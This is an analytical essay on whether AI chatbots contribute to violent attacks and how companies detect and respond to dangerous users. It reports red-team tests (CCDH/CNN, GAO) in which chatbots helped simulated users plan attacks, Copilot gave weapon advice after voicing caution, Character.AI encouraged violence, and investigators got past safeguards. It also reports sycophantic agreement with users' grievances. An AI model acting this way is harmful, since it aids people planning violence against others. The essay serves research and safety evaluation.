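The evidence is strongest for sycophancy. Varga cites research from 2024 which found that training can make chatbots match users' beliefs at the expense of the truth. Friends and relatives often object to extreme ideas, and their objections may be one reason so few people with radical opinions become violent. But an agreeable chatbot would probably agree with a user's doubts too. If a man says that he hates his former manager but would be ashamed to hurt her, the effect may depend on which he says more often.

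Incremental normalisation is plausible for someone whose opinions harden slowly. It is less clear that this happened in Tumbler Ridge, since the attacker was already writing about mass casualties in the spring of 2025. ABC News reports that ChatGPT engaged with her violent fantasies for more than a year before the shooting, so her ideas may have been milder in earlier conversations, but the published excerpts don't include any that show this.

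Invisibility concerns whether anyone can intervene, so it can't explain how a person comes to want violence. Varga also exaggerates it when he argues that radicalisation through AI produces no outward signs until very late. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had worried doctors and police for years. Varga also says that no mechanism existed to carry OpenAI's warning to the authorities. No law or formal channel required the company to pass it on, but its staff could have contacted the police in June, as they did in February, and they decided against it after discussing it.

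People's sense that their beliefs are their own would be the hardest to test. A man who says he reached his conclusions alone might be right, but he could say the same thing if a chatbot had led him to them. Researchers could avoid this problem by recording people's opinions before and after long conversations with a chatbot, instead of relying on their explanations.

### Whether the chatbots made a difference

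All these cases became known because somebody died or was injured, or because an attack nearly happened. Nobody has published a comparable set of cases in which people discussed violence with a chatbot and then did nothing, although there must be far more of them. Without that comparison, even a striking chat log can't show that the chatbot changed what the person did.

Some attackers will have used chatbots by coincidence. If half of all would-be attackers use one for ordinary reasons, about ten of the 20 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States in 2025 would have had chat histories, even if chatbots had no effect on violence. Some of those histories would contain questions about the attack, because people ask chatbots about whatever they are doing. Earlier attackers left similar questions in their search histories.

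Most of the attackers had other problems. The woman in Tumbler Ridge had been suicidal, had left school and was known to the police. The soldier in Las Vegas was grieving for dead comrades, and the Florida suspect was lonely and suicidal. These problems are strong evidence that a chatbot didn't turn any of them from a contented person into a killer. They are weaker evidence against a smaller effect, because vulnerable people are the ones a chatbot might push further. One of Mother Jones's experts said that individual cases don't prove the technology alone can cause violence and that shooters usually have several influences.

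A chatbot might also affect an attack without causing it. It could make the attack happen sooner, increase the number of victims or keep the person from dropping the plan. In Florida, the final answer about the gun came too late to have created the suspect's intention, but it might have affected how many people he shot. In Tumbler Ridge, the alleged promises of fame came months before the attack, early enough that they could have influenced whether it happened.

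National figures put a rough upper limit on how much chatbots have increased the number of attacks. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT in 2025, and American mass killings fell that year to their lowest level since 2006. If chatbots had doubled the number of attacks, some other change would have had to offset the increase. A smaller effect could be missed, because there are about 20 mass public shootings a year and chance typically moves that total by four or five. If chatbots had caused two of them, the total wouldn't show it.

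A direct study of whether chatbot conversations make attacks more likely would have to be very large. Suppose one in 10,000 people with serious violent fantasies attacks someone in a given year, and that regular conversations with a chatbot double the risk to two in 10,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need to follow about 235,000 such people who used chatbots and as many who didn't. Even then, the two groups might differ in other ways. For example, lonely people may be more likely both to use chatbots and to attack someone.

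The Tumbler Ridge logs could allow an easier test, since they contain both refusals and allegedly encouraging replies to the same person. Researchers with the full, dated record could check whether her plans became more specific in the days after an encouraging reply than in the days after a refusal. This comparison would be better evidence than quotations selected by either side, but it would not prove that the replies affected her plans, because her own mood and wording would have influenced which kind of reply she got.

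## How chatbots respond to signs of violent intent

Many of the questions attackers have asked chatbots were ordinary. The suspect in the Florida State University shooting asked ChatGPT how to operate his gun, which any new gun owner might ask. The question looks alarming only alongside his messages about suicide and school shootings.

### Why ordinary requests get through

Suppose a company's filter gives every message a danger score from 0 to 100 and blocks anything above 70. A man who has lost his job writes that he wants his manager to suffer. This scores 40, because many people say such things in anger. The next day he asks when her office closes, which scores 1, and where he can buy a knife, which scores 5. The filter allows all three messages. If the company lowered the threshold enough to block the question about the knife, it would also block people who want one for cooking. Adding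 up the scores wouldn't work either, because a cook might ask fifteen questions about knives, which would total 75.

The danger comes from the combination of a grievance, a particular woman, the time she leaves work and a knife. To recognise it, a system has to interpret each request in light of earlier messages. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which describes the company's safeguards against violence, acknowledges that a message can seem harmless by itself but belong to a worrying pattern, which may stretch over several conversations.

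A sign of violent intent can help a chatbot decide whether to answer a question only if it appears before the chatbot answers. If a man asks about an office and a knife on Monday and mentions his hatred on Tuesday, the chatbot has already answered him. It can refuse his next request, and the company's staff can review his account, but he still has the information from Monday.

This weakness matters most for expressive attackers. Someone who wants to make a nerve agent must eventually ask questions that hardly anyone else asks, so a filter can flag the request from its content alone. Guns, knives and vehicles are so common that questions about them are weak evidence of violent intent.

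### The test of ten chatbots

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate, worked with CNN to test whether chatbots connect messages that show signs of violent intent. In December 2025, their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. The scenarios included school shootings, knife attacks, assassinations and bombings.

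Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes a study in which researchers sent two messages in each conversation suggesting that the user had violence in mind, followed by two requests for information that would help with an attack. They ran every combination twice and collected 720 replies, 72 from each chatbot. They judged whether each reply helped the user or refused, and whether it discouraged violence.

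The chatbots helped in about three-quarters of replies and discouraged the user in 12%. The table combines results from Gizmodo, the Irish Examiner and Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

| Chatbot | Result |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Helped in 100% of replies |
| Meta AI | Helped in 97% |
| ChatGPT | Helped in 61% |
| Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Character.AI and Replika | Helped in more than half |
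| Snapchat's My AI | Refused in more than half |
| Claude | Refused in 68% and discouraged the user in 76% |

With 72 replies per chatbot, chance could move a score like ChatGPT's by about 11 percentage points in either direction. The true margin is wider because the replies came from fewer than 72 scenarios. The gap between Perplexity and Claude is much too large to be due to chance, but the test can't reliably rank chatbots with similar scores.

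Some chatbots seem to have detected the danger and helped anyway. Microsoft's Copilot wrote "I need to be careful here" and then gave detailed advice about weapons. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, encouraged violence in seven cases. In one of them, the character had already recommended an attack when a notice appeared that a filter had removed some content.

My AI and Claude, the two safest chatbots, also differed in how they refused. In one reply, My AI said that it could not provide information about buying guns, a rule it could apply to any user. Claude listed the user's earlier questions, wrote "I have serious concerns about your intentions" and gave him crisis contacts. Only Claude's refusal depended on the earlier messages. A rule against discussing gun purchases would also block hunters' questions, and it would miss a dangerous request about something else.

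Gizmodo reports that Snapchat's My AI is a version of ChatGPT, yet My AI refused more often than ChatGPT did. If that is correct, the difference probably comes from Snapchat's instructions and filters or from the version of the model it used. A company that builds a product on another company's model can therefore make it considerably safer or less safe than the original.

OpenAI called the research methods "flawed and misleading". One reasonable objection is that the percentages don't measure uplift, because a reply could count as help even if it gave the user only a map he could find in seconds. The scores also reward only refusal, so a chatbot that refused every question about maps or knives would have come first. A fairer test would also put the same requests after two harmless messages and count how often the chatbot refused.

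But the test was easy in one respect, because the imaginary boys revealed their interest in violence immediately before asking for help. A real user might reveal his interest over several weeks, and a chatbot that missed the connection within four messages would probably also miss it in a much longer conversation.

Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes, and Google and OpenAI said they had already moved to newer models. Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers, but these would do little to discourage someone who wanted the answer. Google's objection that the researchers had tested an outdated model is fair, but companies often replace a chatbot's model before anyone can publish a test of it.

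Later tests suggest the problem persists. Longreads (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Mother Jones journalist Mark Follman tested ChatGPT's recent safeguards and found clear limits. In October, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models had failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism. The tests measured different things, so the results can't show whether chatbots have improved since December 2025.

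### The government's test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran a more demanding test in the spring of 2026, using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan attacks. Investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to plan a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. Each chatbot produced a plan in less than 12 hours. GAO judged the plans feasible after doing its own research and surveillance and interviewing experts. It published the findings in *Artificial Intelligence* on 18 November.

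The platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts in every case, but the investigators got past these safeguards with widely known techniques.

GAO's investigators asked for things that were dangerous in themselves, which set off the safeguards, so they had to know how to get round them. In the CCDH test, the supposed 13-year-olds asked mostly for ordinary things, and the chatbots usually answered. The two tests used different models at different times, but they suggest that chatbots resist someone planning an elaborate attack more than they resist someone planning a simple one.

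GAO's test shows that determined people could defeat the safeguards, but it can't show how often they would succeed. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators ran the test only once on each platform. If such attempts worked only half the time, four attempts would still all succeed one time in 16. GAO also didn't disclose which platform produced which plan, so nobody can use the results to compare companies.

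The test also does not measure how much the chatbots added. GAO says the platforms assembled existing information within hours rather than weeks or months, but measuring the time saved would have required a second team working on the same attacks without AI. The investigators were also professionals with time and patience, and they did not have to carry out the plans. In the laboratory trial, many novices with a workable plan still failed at the practical work.

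All four companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the spring. Even a safeguard that fails to stop someone can be useful if somebody follows it up, because a person who has lost an account and got around several refusals gives the company much better reason to investigate than someone who has asked one odd question.

### Refusing and de-escalating

OpenAI trains its models to refuse instructions, tactics and planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but to discuss violence for historical, educational or preventive purposes. It also uses an approach it calls safe completion, in which the model refuses the unsafe part of a request and answers the rest. Someone who asked why a bombing happened and how the bomber built the device would get an answer only to the first question.

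To de-escalate, a chatbot responds to the person's state of mind. It might acknowledge that he feels humiliated without agreeing that anyone deserves to die for it, ask what has happened, and encourage him to talk to someone he trusts. Crisis resources are more standardised. ChatGPT shows users in distress the services available where they live and, in the most serious cases, tells them to seek emergency help.

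OpenAI describes these resources mainly as help for people at risk of harming themselves, but they could also reach many potential attackers, because most mass shooters are suicidal before or during the attack. But the resources may seem irrelevant to someone who talks only about revenge. They are also easy to ignore when they appear too often. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT recommended professional help to the Tumbler Ridge attacker more than 500 times.

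In the deterrence formula, a refusal lowers the chance of success (q), while de-escalation lowers the value of the act to the attacker (V). If an undecided man has a V + N of 2, a q of 0.8 and an expected cost of 1.5, his expected benefit is 1.6, so he narrowly decides to attack. A refusal that lowered q to 0.7 would cut the benefit to 1.4, and a conversation that lowered V + N to 1.8 would cut it to 1.44. Either would be enough to stop him. If V + N were 10, the same reductions would leave his expected benefit at 7 or more, and he would still attack.

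Refusing to help and trying to change the user's mind therefore both work best on people who are still undecided. A refusal stops working as soon as the user finds the information elsewhere, but a change of mind persists when the user opens another chatbot.

De-escalation is harder to do well, though. A chatbot that tries to be sympathetic may end up agreeing with the grievance. A user's trust could help the chatbot calm them down, but it also makes a bad answer more dangerous.

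*Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), by the extremism research organisation ISD, sets out a method for assessing how chatbots may affect the risk of radicalisation in conversations about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes how the Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, tried its Elevate test on 11 chatbots to find out what happens when a user brings them a grievance. Both methods examine an earlier step on the pathway to violence than the CCDH and GAO tests, which began with a user who already wanted help with an attack.

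A chatbot can refuse a request and try to de-escalate in the same message, as Claude did in the CCDH test when it withheld the information and offered help. A refusal alone is easier to train and test, but it leaves the user's grievance in place and adds another rejection.

### Carrying a warning from one chat to the next

A user can hide his earlier messages from a chatbot by opening a new chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy called safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a specially trained model writes when a conversation raises a serious concern about suicide, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT can consider these notes if the user later asks for something that could be dangerous in light of the earlier conversation. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says they are not a general memory of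 the user.

OpenAI tested the change on conversations it had designed to resemble high-risk situations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. When the warning and the request came in separate conversations, safe responses to users who might harm others improved by 52% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. The improvement was 39% for suicide and self-harm.

The 52% figure compares the model's performance with and without the updates on deliberately difficult cases. It doesn't mean that ChatGPT became 52% safer in ordinary use or that 52% fewer users became violent. OpenAI doesn't give the rate of safe responses before or after the change, or say whether the figure is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. The two readings give very different results, as this table shows using invented starting rates.

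| Safe responses before | After a 52% relative increase | After a rise of 52 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 62% |
| 25% | 38% | 77% |
| 40% | 61% | 92% |
| 60% | 91% | Impossible |

OpenAI's wording fits a relative increase slightly better. On either reading, the old rate of safe responses can't have been above about 66%, because the new rate can't exceed 100%. So before the increase, at least a third of the responses in these hard cases were not the intended safe ones.

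In long single conversations, the improvement for harm to others was only 16%, probably because the model could already read the earlier messages. Across separate conversations, the summaries gave it information it might not otherwise have had.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could hide serious mistakes. If 1 is the lowest score, small errors in most notes could produce that average, but so could one note in six being completely wrong and the rest perfect. A false note that a user had threatened a colleague could make ChatGPT wary of him for no reason. OpenAI found no meaningful preference among users between ordinary replies with and without the notes, which suggests that such mistakes don't often spoil everyday chats, but this is weaker evidence about the few people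 who are the subject of a false note.

How long OpenAI keeps the notes also matters because some attackers prepare for months. If notes expired after a few weeks, OpenAI could connect a threat with a question asked soon afterwards but could miss a plan that developed slowly. And if OpenAI attaches the notes to an account, they would not help with someone who opens a second account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did.

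### The limits of October 2026

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced further restrictions, to begin within weeks. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes the restrictions for all users and for teenagers, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds the restriction for people whose recent chats contain warning signs.

| Users | What changes |
|---|---|
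| Everyone | ChatGPT gives less detail about past mass attacks and attackers. It won't reconstruct an attack or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. |
| People whose recent chats show warning signs of violence | ChatGPT answers more cautiously if someone could misuse the information. |
| People OpenAI believes to be under 18 | ChatGPT withholds practical information about weapons and security systems, even if nothing suggests violent intent. |

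OpenAI estimates a user's age from signals such as behaviour. If it mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult can prove their age through an outside verification company.

The limits on what chatbots say about past attacks apply whatever the user's reasons. They cover the weapons an attacker used and how he got them, even if those details are available elsewhere online. Users can still ask how an attack affected victims and communities, and what warning signs to look for.

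ChatGPT can automatically end a chat when the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously hurting another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account. Both measures apply to all users, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

The refusal to compare death tolls is consistent with the research on imitation. But the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say ChatGPT wrote a fake news report about an attack that a user had only imagined, and limits on discussing past attacks wouldn't necessarily prevent that. Ending the chat might have prevented it, if the system had detected the user's fixation.

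The measure in the second row of the table probably does the most to correct the weakness found in the CCDH test. It lets ChatGPT keep answering ordinary questions for most people while being more careful with someone who has talked about killing, but its success depends on whether the system identifies the right people.

### What the safeguards cost

Limits on discussing past attacks will inconvenience people with good reasons to ask. Researchers compare how attackers obtained their weapons to learn which laws might have stopped them. A survivor may want to know how the man who shot her got his gun, perhaps for a lawsuit or a campaign. A novelist who writes from a killer's point of view could appear fixated on violence and have the chat ended, and eventually the account temporarily suspended.

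Most of the facts are available elsewhere, so the limits delay these people more than they deprive them of information. The limits also keep little information from a potential attacker. The stronger argument for them is that a chatbot willingly discussing past killers might feed a fixation, regardless of which facts it shares.

A refused user can also try another company's chatbot. Suppose that 100 people ask for help with an attack, the first chatbot refuses them all, and 60 try a second one. If the second chatbot helps three-quarters of the time, the average in the CCDH test, 45 people get help and 55 of the original 100 do not. The refusals would still be worthwhile, but only about half as effective as the first company would conclude from its own figures. The company would also be unable to see what the most persistent people did next.

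When a chatbot ends a chat with a user in crisis, the worst effect may be cutting off a conversation that was helping. Threat assessors describe many young attackers as ambivalent, and someone who talks about violence at two in the morning may have nobody else to talk to. If the chat closes without warning, that user loses a chance to reconsider.

Continuing the conversation could make things worse if the chatbot has started to agree with a user's grievance or help them imagine the attack. Ending the chat is better than letting such a conversation go on, but worse than a conversation that calms the user down. A reasonable order would be to refuse dangerous information at once, keep talking for as long as the user responds to anything else, and end the chat if they keep returning to the same fantasy. The last message should tell them how to reach a person.

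Teenagers may be in a better position here than adults. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents who have linked their accounts to a child's if it deactivates the child's account over violence, and it is working on alerts for temporary suspensions. So when a teenager loses access to the chatbot, an adult who knows him may start paying attention. In April, OpenAI said it would soon let adults choose a trusted contact to be notified when they might need support, but this would help only those who had named someone in advance.

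### Whether safer replies reduce violence

CCDH and GAO examined what chatbots produced for researchers who had no intention of hurting anyone, and OpenAI scored its model's replies in simulated conversations. None of these tests measured violence, and a reply can meet every safety criterion without having any effect on the person who reads it.

Attacks are too rare to serve as the outcome of a practical experiment, but a company could measure how often people return to the subject of violence after a flagged conversation. When its system flags a conversation about violence, the company could randomly either end the chat or continue with an attempt at de-escalation, after making sure that neither response gave dangerous help. It could then compare how many people in each group returned to the subject within a month. If 40% returned after one response and 35% after the other, about 1,500 people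 in each group would give the company an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The result would still need careful interpretation, because someone who stops mentioning violence to ChatGPT may have calmed down, learned what ends a chat, or moved to another chatbot, where OpenAI can't see his messages. A follow-up survey could help separate these explanations, although the people of most concern would be the least likely to answer it.

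## Telling dangerous users from everyone else

A chatbot can be more careful with dangerous users only if the company can recognise them. Unlike a threat assessor, the company can't interview a user or talk to his relatives. It has little besides what he types, which reveals some of the eight warning behaviours much better than others.

| Warning behaviour | How it might appear in chats | What the company usually can't see |
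|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Questions that suggest research or planning | Purchases, visits to the place, a gun he already owns |
| Fixation | The same person or injustice comes up more and more | Damage to his work and friendships, unless he mentions it |
| Identification | He calls himself a soldier or compares himself to a past killer | His clothes, photographs and posts on other sites |
| Novel aggression | He describes a first violent act | The act, if he says nothing about it |
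| Energy burst | A sudden increase in questions about the target | Activity away from the chatbot |
| Leakage | He says he intends to hurt someone | What he has told his friends |
| Last resort | He writes that he has no other choice, or says goodbye | His mood and behaviour at home |
| Directly communicated threat | He asks for help wording a threat | Threats he makes in person |

Fixation, identification and last-resort language mostly concern what a person thinks and feels, so they can appear in text. Research for an attack can also appear in text, but much of the preparation happens offline.

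Other organisations may hold information that an AI company lacks. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had made a game on the Roblox platform that simulated a mass shooting, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Roblox could have found the game and OpenAI could have found the attacker's ChatGPT conversations, but neither company could have found what the other held. The police knew that there had been guns in the house. Schools have the same problem. CNA's *BTAM Lessons Learned From Incidents of Violence* (2026), a review by an American research organisation, warns that nobody can see the full risk when people, departments and agencies each keep their own information.

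### Why patterns matter more than single messages

A single message can't show that a preoccupation is growing. Many people curse their manager on the day she dismisses them. Far fewer go on to bring her up in two conversations that week, five the next and twelve the week after, while their other interests disappear.

Several signs together are also stronger evidence than one. Suppose one user in 12 million will carry out an attack, and each of four signs is 20 times as common among future attackers as among other users. Someone who shows one sign has about a one in 600,000 chance of attacking. If the signs were unrelated to each other, someone who showed all four would have a chance of about one in 75:

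20 × 20 × 20 × 20 ÷ 12,000,000 = 1/75

Real warning signs are correlated, though. A lonely, humiliated man may show several at once without intending to hurt anyone, so the fourth sign adds much less evidence of danger than the first.

An assessment can also go out of date. In one of CNA's cases, a school team assessed a student and provided a month of counselling. Over the following months, several adults and students took new concerns about the teenager to the same administrator, but nobody acted on them before the shooting. CNA concludes that schools need to keep monitoring a student even after an assessment finds no current threat.

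To follow this advice, an AI company would have to keep and compare conversations for months, including those of people who have done nothing wrong. It would also have little research to guide it. Windeler and Rice note in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that few studies have examined long conversations about violent extremism.

### Stories, jokes, fears and unwanted thoughts

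People mention violence to chatbots for many harmless reasons. A novelist may write as a killer for weeks, which looks like identification. A woman whose former partner has threatened her may ask about his gun and what he might do next, and out of context her questions could look like planning. Other people have intrusive thoughts, which are unwanted images of hurting someone that horrify them. They may describe the violence in detail and ask repeatedly whether they are dangerous, which can resemble leakage and fixation.

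A person's attitude to the violence they describe is a useful clue to whether they are dangerous. Someone with intrusive violent thoughts usually dreads them, while the Tumbler Ridge attacker allegedly told ChatGPT that she enjoyed hers. But this clue can mislead, because an attacker can claim to be writing a novel and a frightened person can sound angry.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model recognises violent thoughts in real conversations. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm from using chatbots, all of whom showed signs of delusion. The model scored each message from 0 to 10, with the three preceding messages as context, and the researchers counted only very high scores as violent thoughts. The model flagged 133 messages.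 Two researchers read all 133 and confirmed 82 (62%).

The researchers had revised their instructions several times, partly to help the model tell role-play from sincere statements. The users they studied were much more troubled than average, so the same tool would probably be wrong more often among ordinary users. They also looked only for violent thoughts, which are far more common than plans to attack.

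People find these distinctions hard too. K-12 Dive reports that it was difficult to tell whether the threat was real or a joke in 40% of the cases studied in *An Exploration of K–12 School Shooting Threats in the United States*, by Peterson, Densley and colleagues.

Many American schools already use software to look for signs of danger in what students write. In Lawrence, Kansas, a program called Gaggle sent the school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that district officials considered almost two-thirds of the alerts non-issues, including over 200 from homework. The officials also say the technology has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

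### The base-rate problem

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, or how common attackers are among all users. To use invented numbers, suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and 100 of them will attack someone this year. An automated detector catches 90% of the future attackers and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else. A second review then keeps 80% of the true flags and one in 1,000 of the false ones.

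| Stage | Future attackers | Other users | Share who will attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | about 1.2 billion | 0.000008% |
| After the detector | 90 | about 120,000 | 0.07% |
| After the second review | 72 | 120 | 37.5% |

The detector is rarely wrong about any given user, but only about one in 1,300 of its flags is correct, because there are 12 million harmless users for every attacker. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the difficulty, in a footnote, to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The attackers in this example are 1,200 times rarer than that.

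The second review leaves a list of 192 people, more than a third of whom will attack. That is short enough for experts to investigate each person carefully, but the company has now missed 28 of the 100 attackers.

Real results would probably be worse, because both stages are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If the company measured the reviewer's error rate on ordinary conversations, the figure would be too low, because the detector has already removed the easy cases and the remaining false flags include the most realistic fiction and the darkest jokes. Suppose 1% of the 120,000 people falsely flagged, or 1,200, wrote something so convincing that the reviewer keeps half of them on the list. The second review then leaves about 720 false flags instead of 120, and only 9% of the people on the list will attack. A reviewer who looks at new information, such as older conversations, is less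 likely to repeat the detector's mistakes than one who rereads the same few messages.

If there were ten future attackers instead of 100, only about 6% of the flags that survived the original second review would be right. If the detector made 120,000 new mistakes every week instead of once a year, it would raise about six million false flags a year.

The company would also struggle to find out how many attackers it missed. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental health chatbot called Ash, clinicians estimated missed risks by reading a random sample of 600 conversations without knowing how the automated systems had judged them. If reviewers find no missed cases among n conversations, the true rate is probably below 3/n, or 0.5% for 600 conversations.

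That limit is useful for a common problem, but 0.5% of 1.2 billion users is six million people. To show in the same way that fewer than one in 12 million users was a missed attacker, reviewers would have to check 36 million randomly chosen users and find none.

Describing a typical attacker doesn't solve the problem either. Profiles of school shooters match so many other students that schools and police could never pick out the actual shooter (Education Next, 2023). After experts debated profiling at a conference in 1999, the FBI published a report that argued against it. Threat assessors look for changes in behaviour instead, which narrows the search but still leaves many harmless people.

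### Predicting attacks or finding people who need help

If the company wants to predict attacks, all 120,000 false flags are failures. But many of the people wrongly flagged might be in serious trouble. If 30% were, the detector would have found 36,000 people who needed help, while correctly flagging only 90 attackers.

One user in Moore and colleagues' study believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against conscious AI systems and that he had to kill its employees. He died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. A prediction that he would kill OpenAI employees would have been wrong, but he did need urgent help.

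The two aims also justify different responses. A company can offer a helpline on weak evidence, because an unnecessary offer takes only a few seconds of a user's time. It needs much stronger evidence before it involves the police. A woman in Florida faces a felony charge after telling Anthropic's chatbot Claude about her violent ideas, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026).

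People who need help also far outnumber future attackers. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be 1.8 million people a week, or 18,000 for every future attacker in the example. No company could employ enough trained staff to assess each of them at length, so most of the help would have to come from the chatbot's own replies and from outside services.

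School threat assessment aims mainly to help. CNA (2026) reports that most assessed students never need a plan to manage the risk, because the team finds no threat or only a passing one. Two large studies found that about 10% of assessed cases ended in an attack. According to NCJA, in more than 23,000 Florida assessments, students carried out about 6% of the threats, and fewer than 1% of threats led to serious injuries. These rates are far higher than the detector's 0.07%, probably because the assessments usually begin with a known threat or a report from someone who knows the student.

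The harm from a false flag depends largely on what follows it. Maeng, Winter and colleagues (2025) found in *How prevalent are adverse academic outcomes following a school threat assessment?* that 2,287 assessed students in Florida high schools dropped out at a rate similar to other students. In contrast, Lurye reports that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in another part of Florida led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations over four years. Some of those students may have been in real danger, but a lawyer who works on such cases said many children remember the experience as traumatic.

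Helping the people a detector flags also makes the detector harder to evaluate. If help stops someone who would have attacked, the flag looks like a false positive.

### Language models as threat assessors

Two trained people needed 2.5 and 3 hours to score a TRAP-18 case for Acklin and colleagues, while ChatGPT-4o scored the same case in less than two minutes. Assessing the detector's 120,000 flags at three hours each would take about 180 full-time staff a year.

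The researchers gave ChatGPT a guide to the instrument and a 2,850-word summary of a real case, with identifying details disguised. The man in it had a severe paranoid psychosis and a personal grievance but no political ideology. ChatGPT and both humans found fixation, leakage and a direct threat, and marked the other five warning behaviours as absent. They agreed less on the ten distal characteristics. The table shows their agreement as kappa scores, where 1 is perfect.

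| Scorers compared | Eight warning behaviours | Ten distal characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| The two humans | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| ChatGPT and the first human | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| ChatGPT and the second human | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| Five repeated runs of ChatGPT | 0.69 | 0.67 |

After the researchers reworded one confusing item, ChatGPT's agreement on the distal characteristics rose to 0.31 with the second human but fell to 0.48 with the first.

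ChatGPT's perfect score on the warning behaviours was partly luck. It matched the humans on all eight in only two of the five repeated runs. In one of the others it missed the fixation, and in the remaining two it reported a behaviour that both humans had marked as absent, identification in one run and last-resort behaviour in the other.

ChatGPT also repeated some mistakes, judged against the humans' answers. All five runs marked two distal characteristics as present that both humans had marked as absent. A company that used one model as both detector and reviewer would probably miss errors like these.

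A single case can't establish how accurate ChatGPT is in general. In this one, someone had also already gathered the important facts into a few pages, while a company would start with thousands of raw messages. Acklin and colleagues want human assessors to keep control until several studies have shown that AI is reliable and valid for this work.

Riedman describes a somewhat larger test in *Ep 59. Can AI and LLMs like ChatGPT assess school shooting threats?*, a podcast episode about his doctoral research. Six language models rated the severity of six fictitious school threats that 245 police officers had rated in an earlier study. The models' average ratings were within one point of the officers', with no statistically significant difference, and the models' ratings varied less.

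Riedman suggests that schools without trained experts could rely on a model alone to assess threats, but the evidence is too weak to support this. With only six scenarios, a test could easily miss a real difference, and nobody can know which of the invented threats would have led to an attack. Lower variation is an advantage if the models are right, but they could all share the same error.

Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, trained three small language models to recognise dangerous language. The models did better than older methods, even when dangerous texts were very rare in the data. This result is encouraging for the first stage of a detector, but recognising threatening language is easier than predicting who will act on it. None of these three studies compared a model's judgements with what people later did.

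### Who gets flagged by mistake

A detector with a low overall error rate may still wrongly flag some groups far more often than others. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 840,000 of 1.2 billion. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one in 10,000 users overall, or 120,000 people, but one in 100 of this group, because people who feel persecuted often write about enemies and self-defence. The group would then receive 8,400 false flags, or 7% of the total, despite being 0.07% of users.

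Mental disorder is one of TRAP-18's distal characteristics, but most people with a disorder are not dangerous, and a model might give it too much weight. Earlier research cited by Moore and colleagues found that chatbots expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions. A company shouldn't ignore signs of illness, because some users who show them urgently need care, but the signs are a better reason to offer help than to suspect an attack.

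There is less direct evidence about ethnic and other minorities. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) gave models descriptions of conflicts and found that their responses varied considerably with the demographic persona the researchers assigned. Some of the differences contradicted findings in criminology. The study didn't measure how often a detector would wrongly flag real members of each group, but its results are a reason to check. It also warns that models can miss what is happening offline and misread socially nuanced language. For example, a model could mistake friends teasing each other in violent slang for enemies.

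Detectors may also treat ideologies unequally. For *Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines*, a researcher posed as seven kinds of extremist on an AI companion app. The app usually pushed back against far-right and misogynist users but often encouraged those who wanted society to collapse. The article's explanation is that filters react to notorious words and miss the same hostility in more abstract language. The researcher ran each scenario only three times, on one app, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere. But if the explanation is right, a filter could flag a crude joke and miss a calm argument for murder.

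Teenagers are especially likely to suffer from such mistakes because schools monitor what many of them write. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl's friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. She answered with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans, which set off her school's monitoring software. Lurye reports that police arrested her that morning and that, according to her mother, she was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell.

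Monitoring can hurt teenagers even if nobody suspects them of violence. According to Newsday, records from schools in Vancouver, Washington, showed that alerts may have revealed to officials that at least six students were gay, transgender or struggling with their gender identity. But a company can't just discount what teenagers say, because young attackers often reveal their plans.

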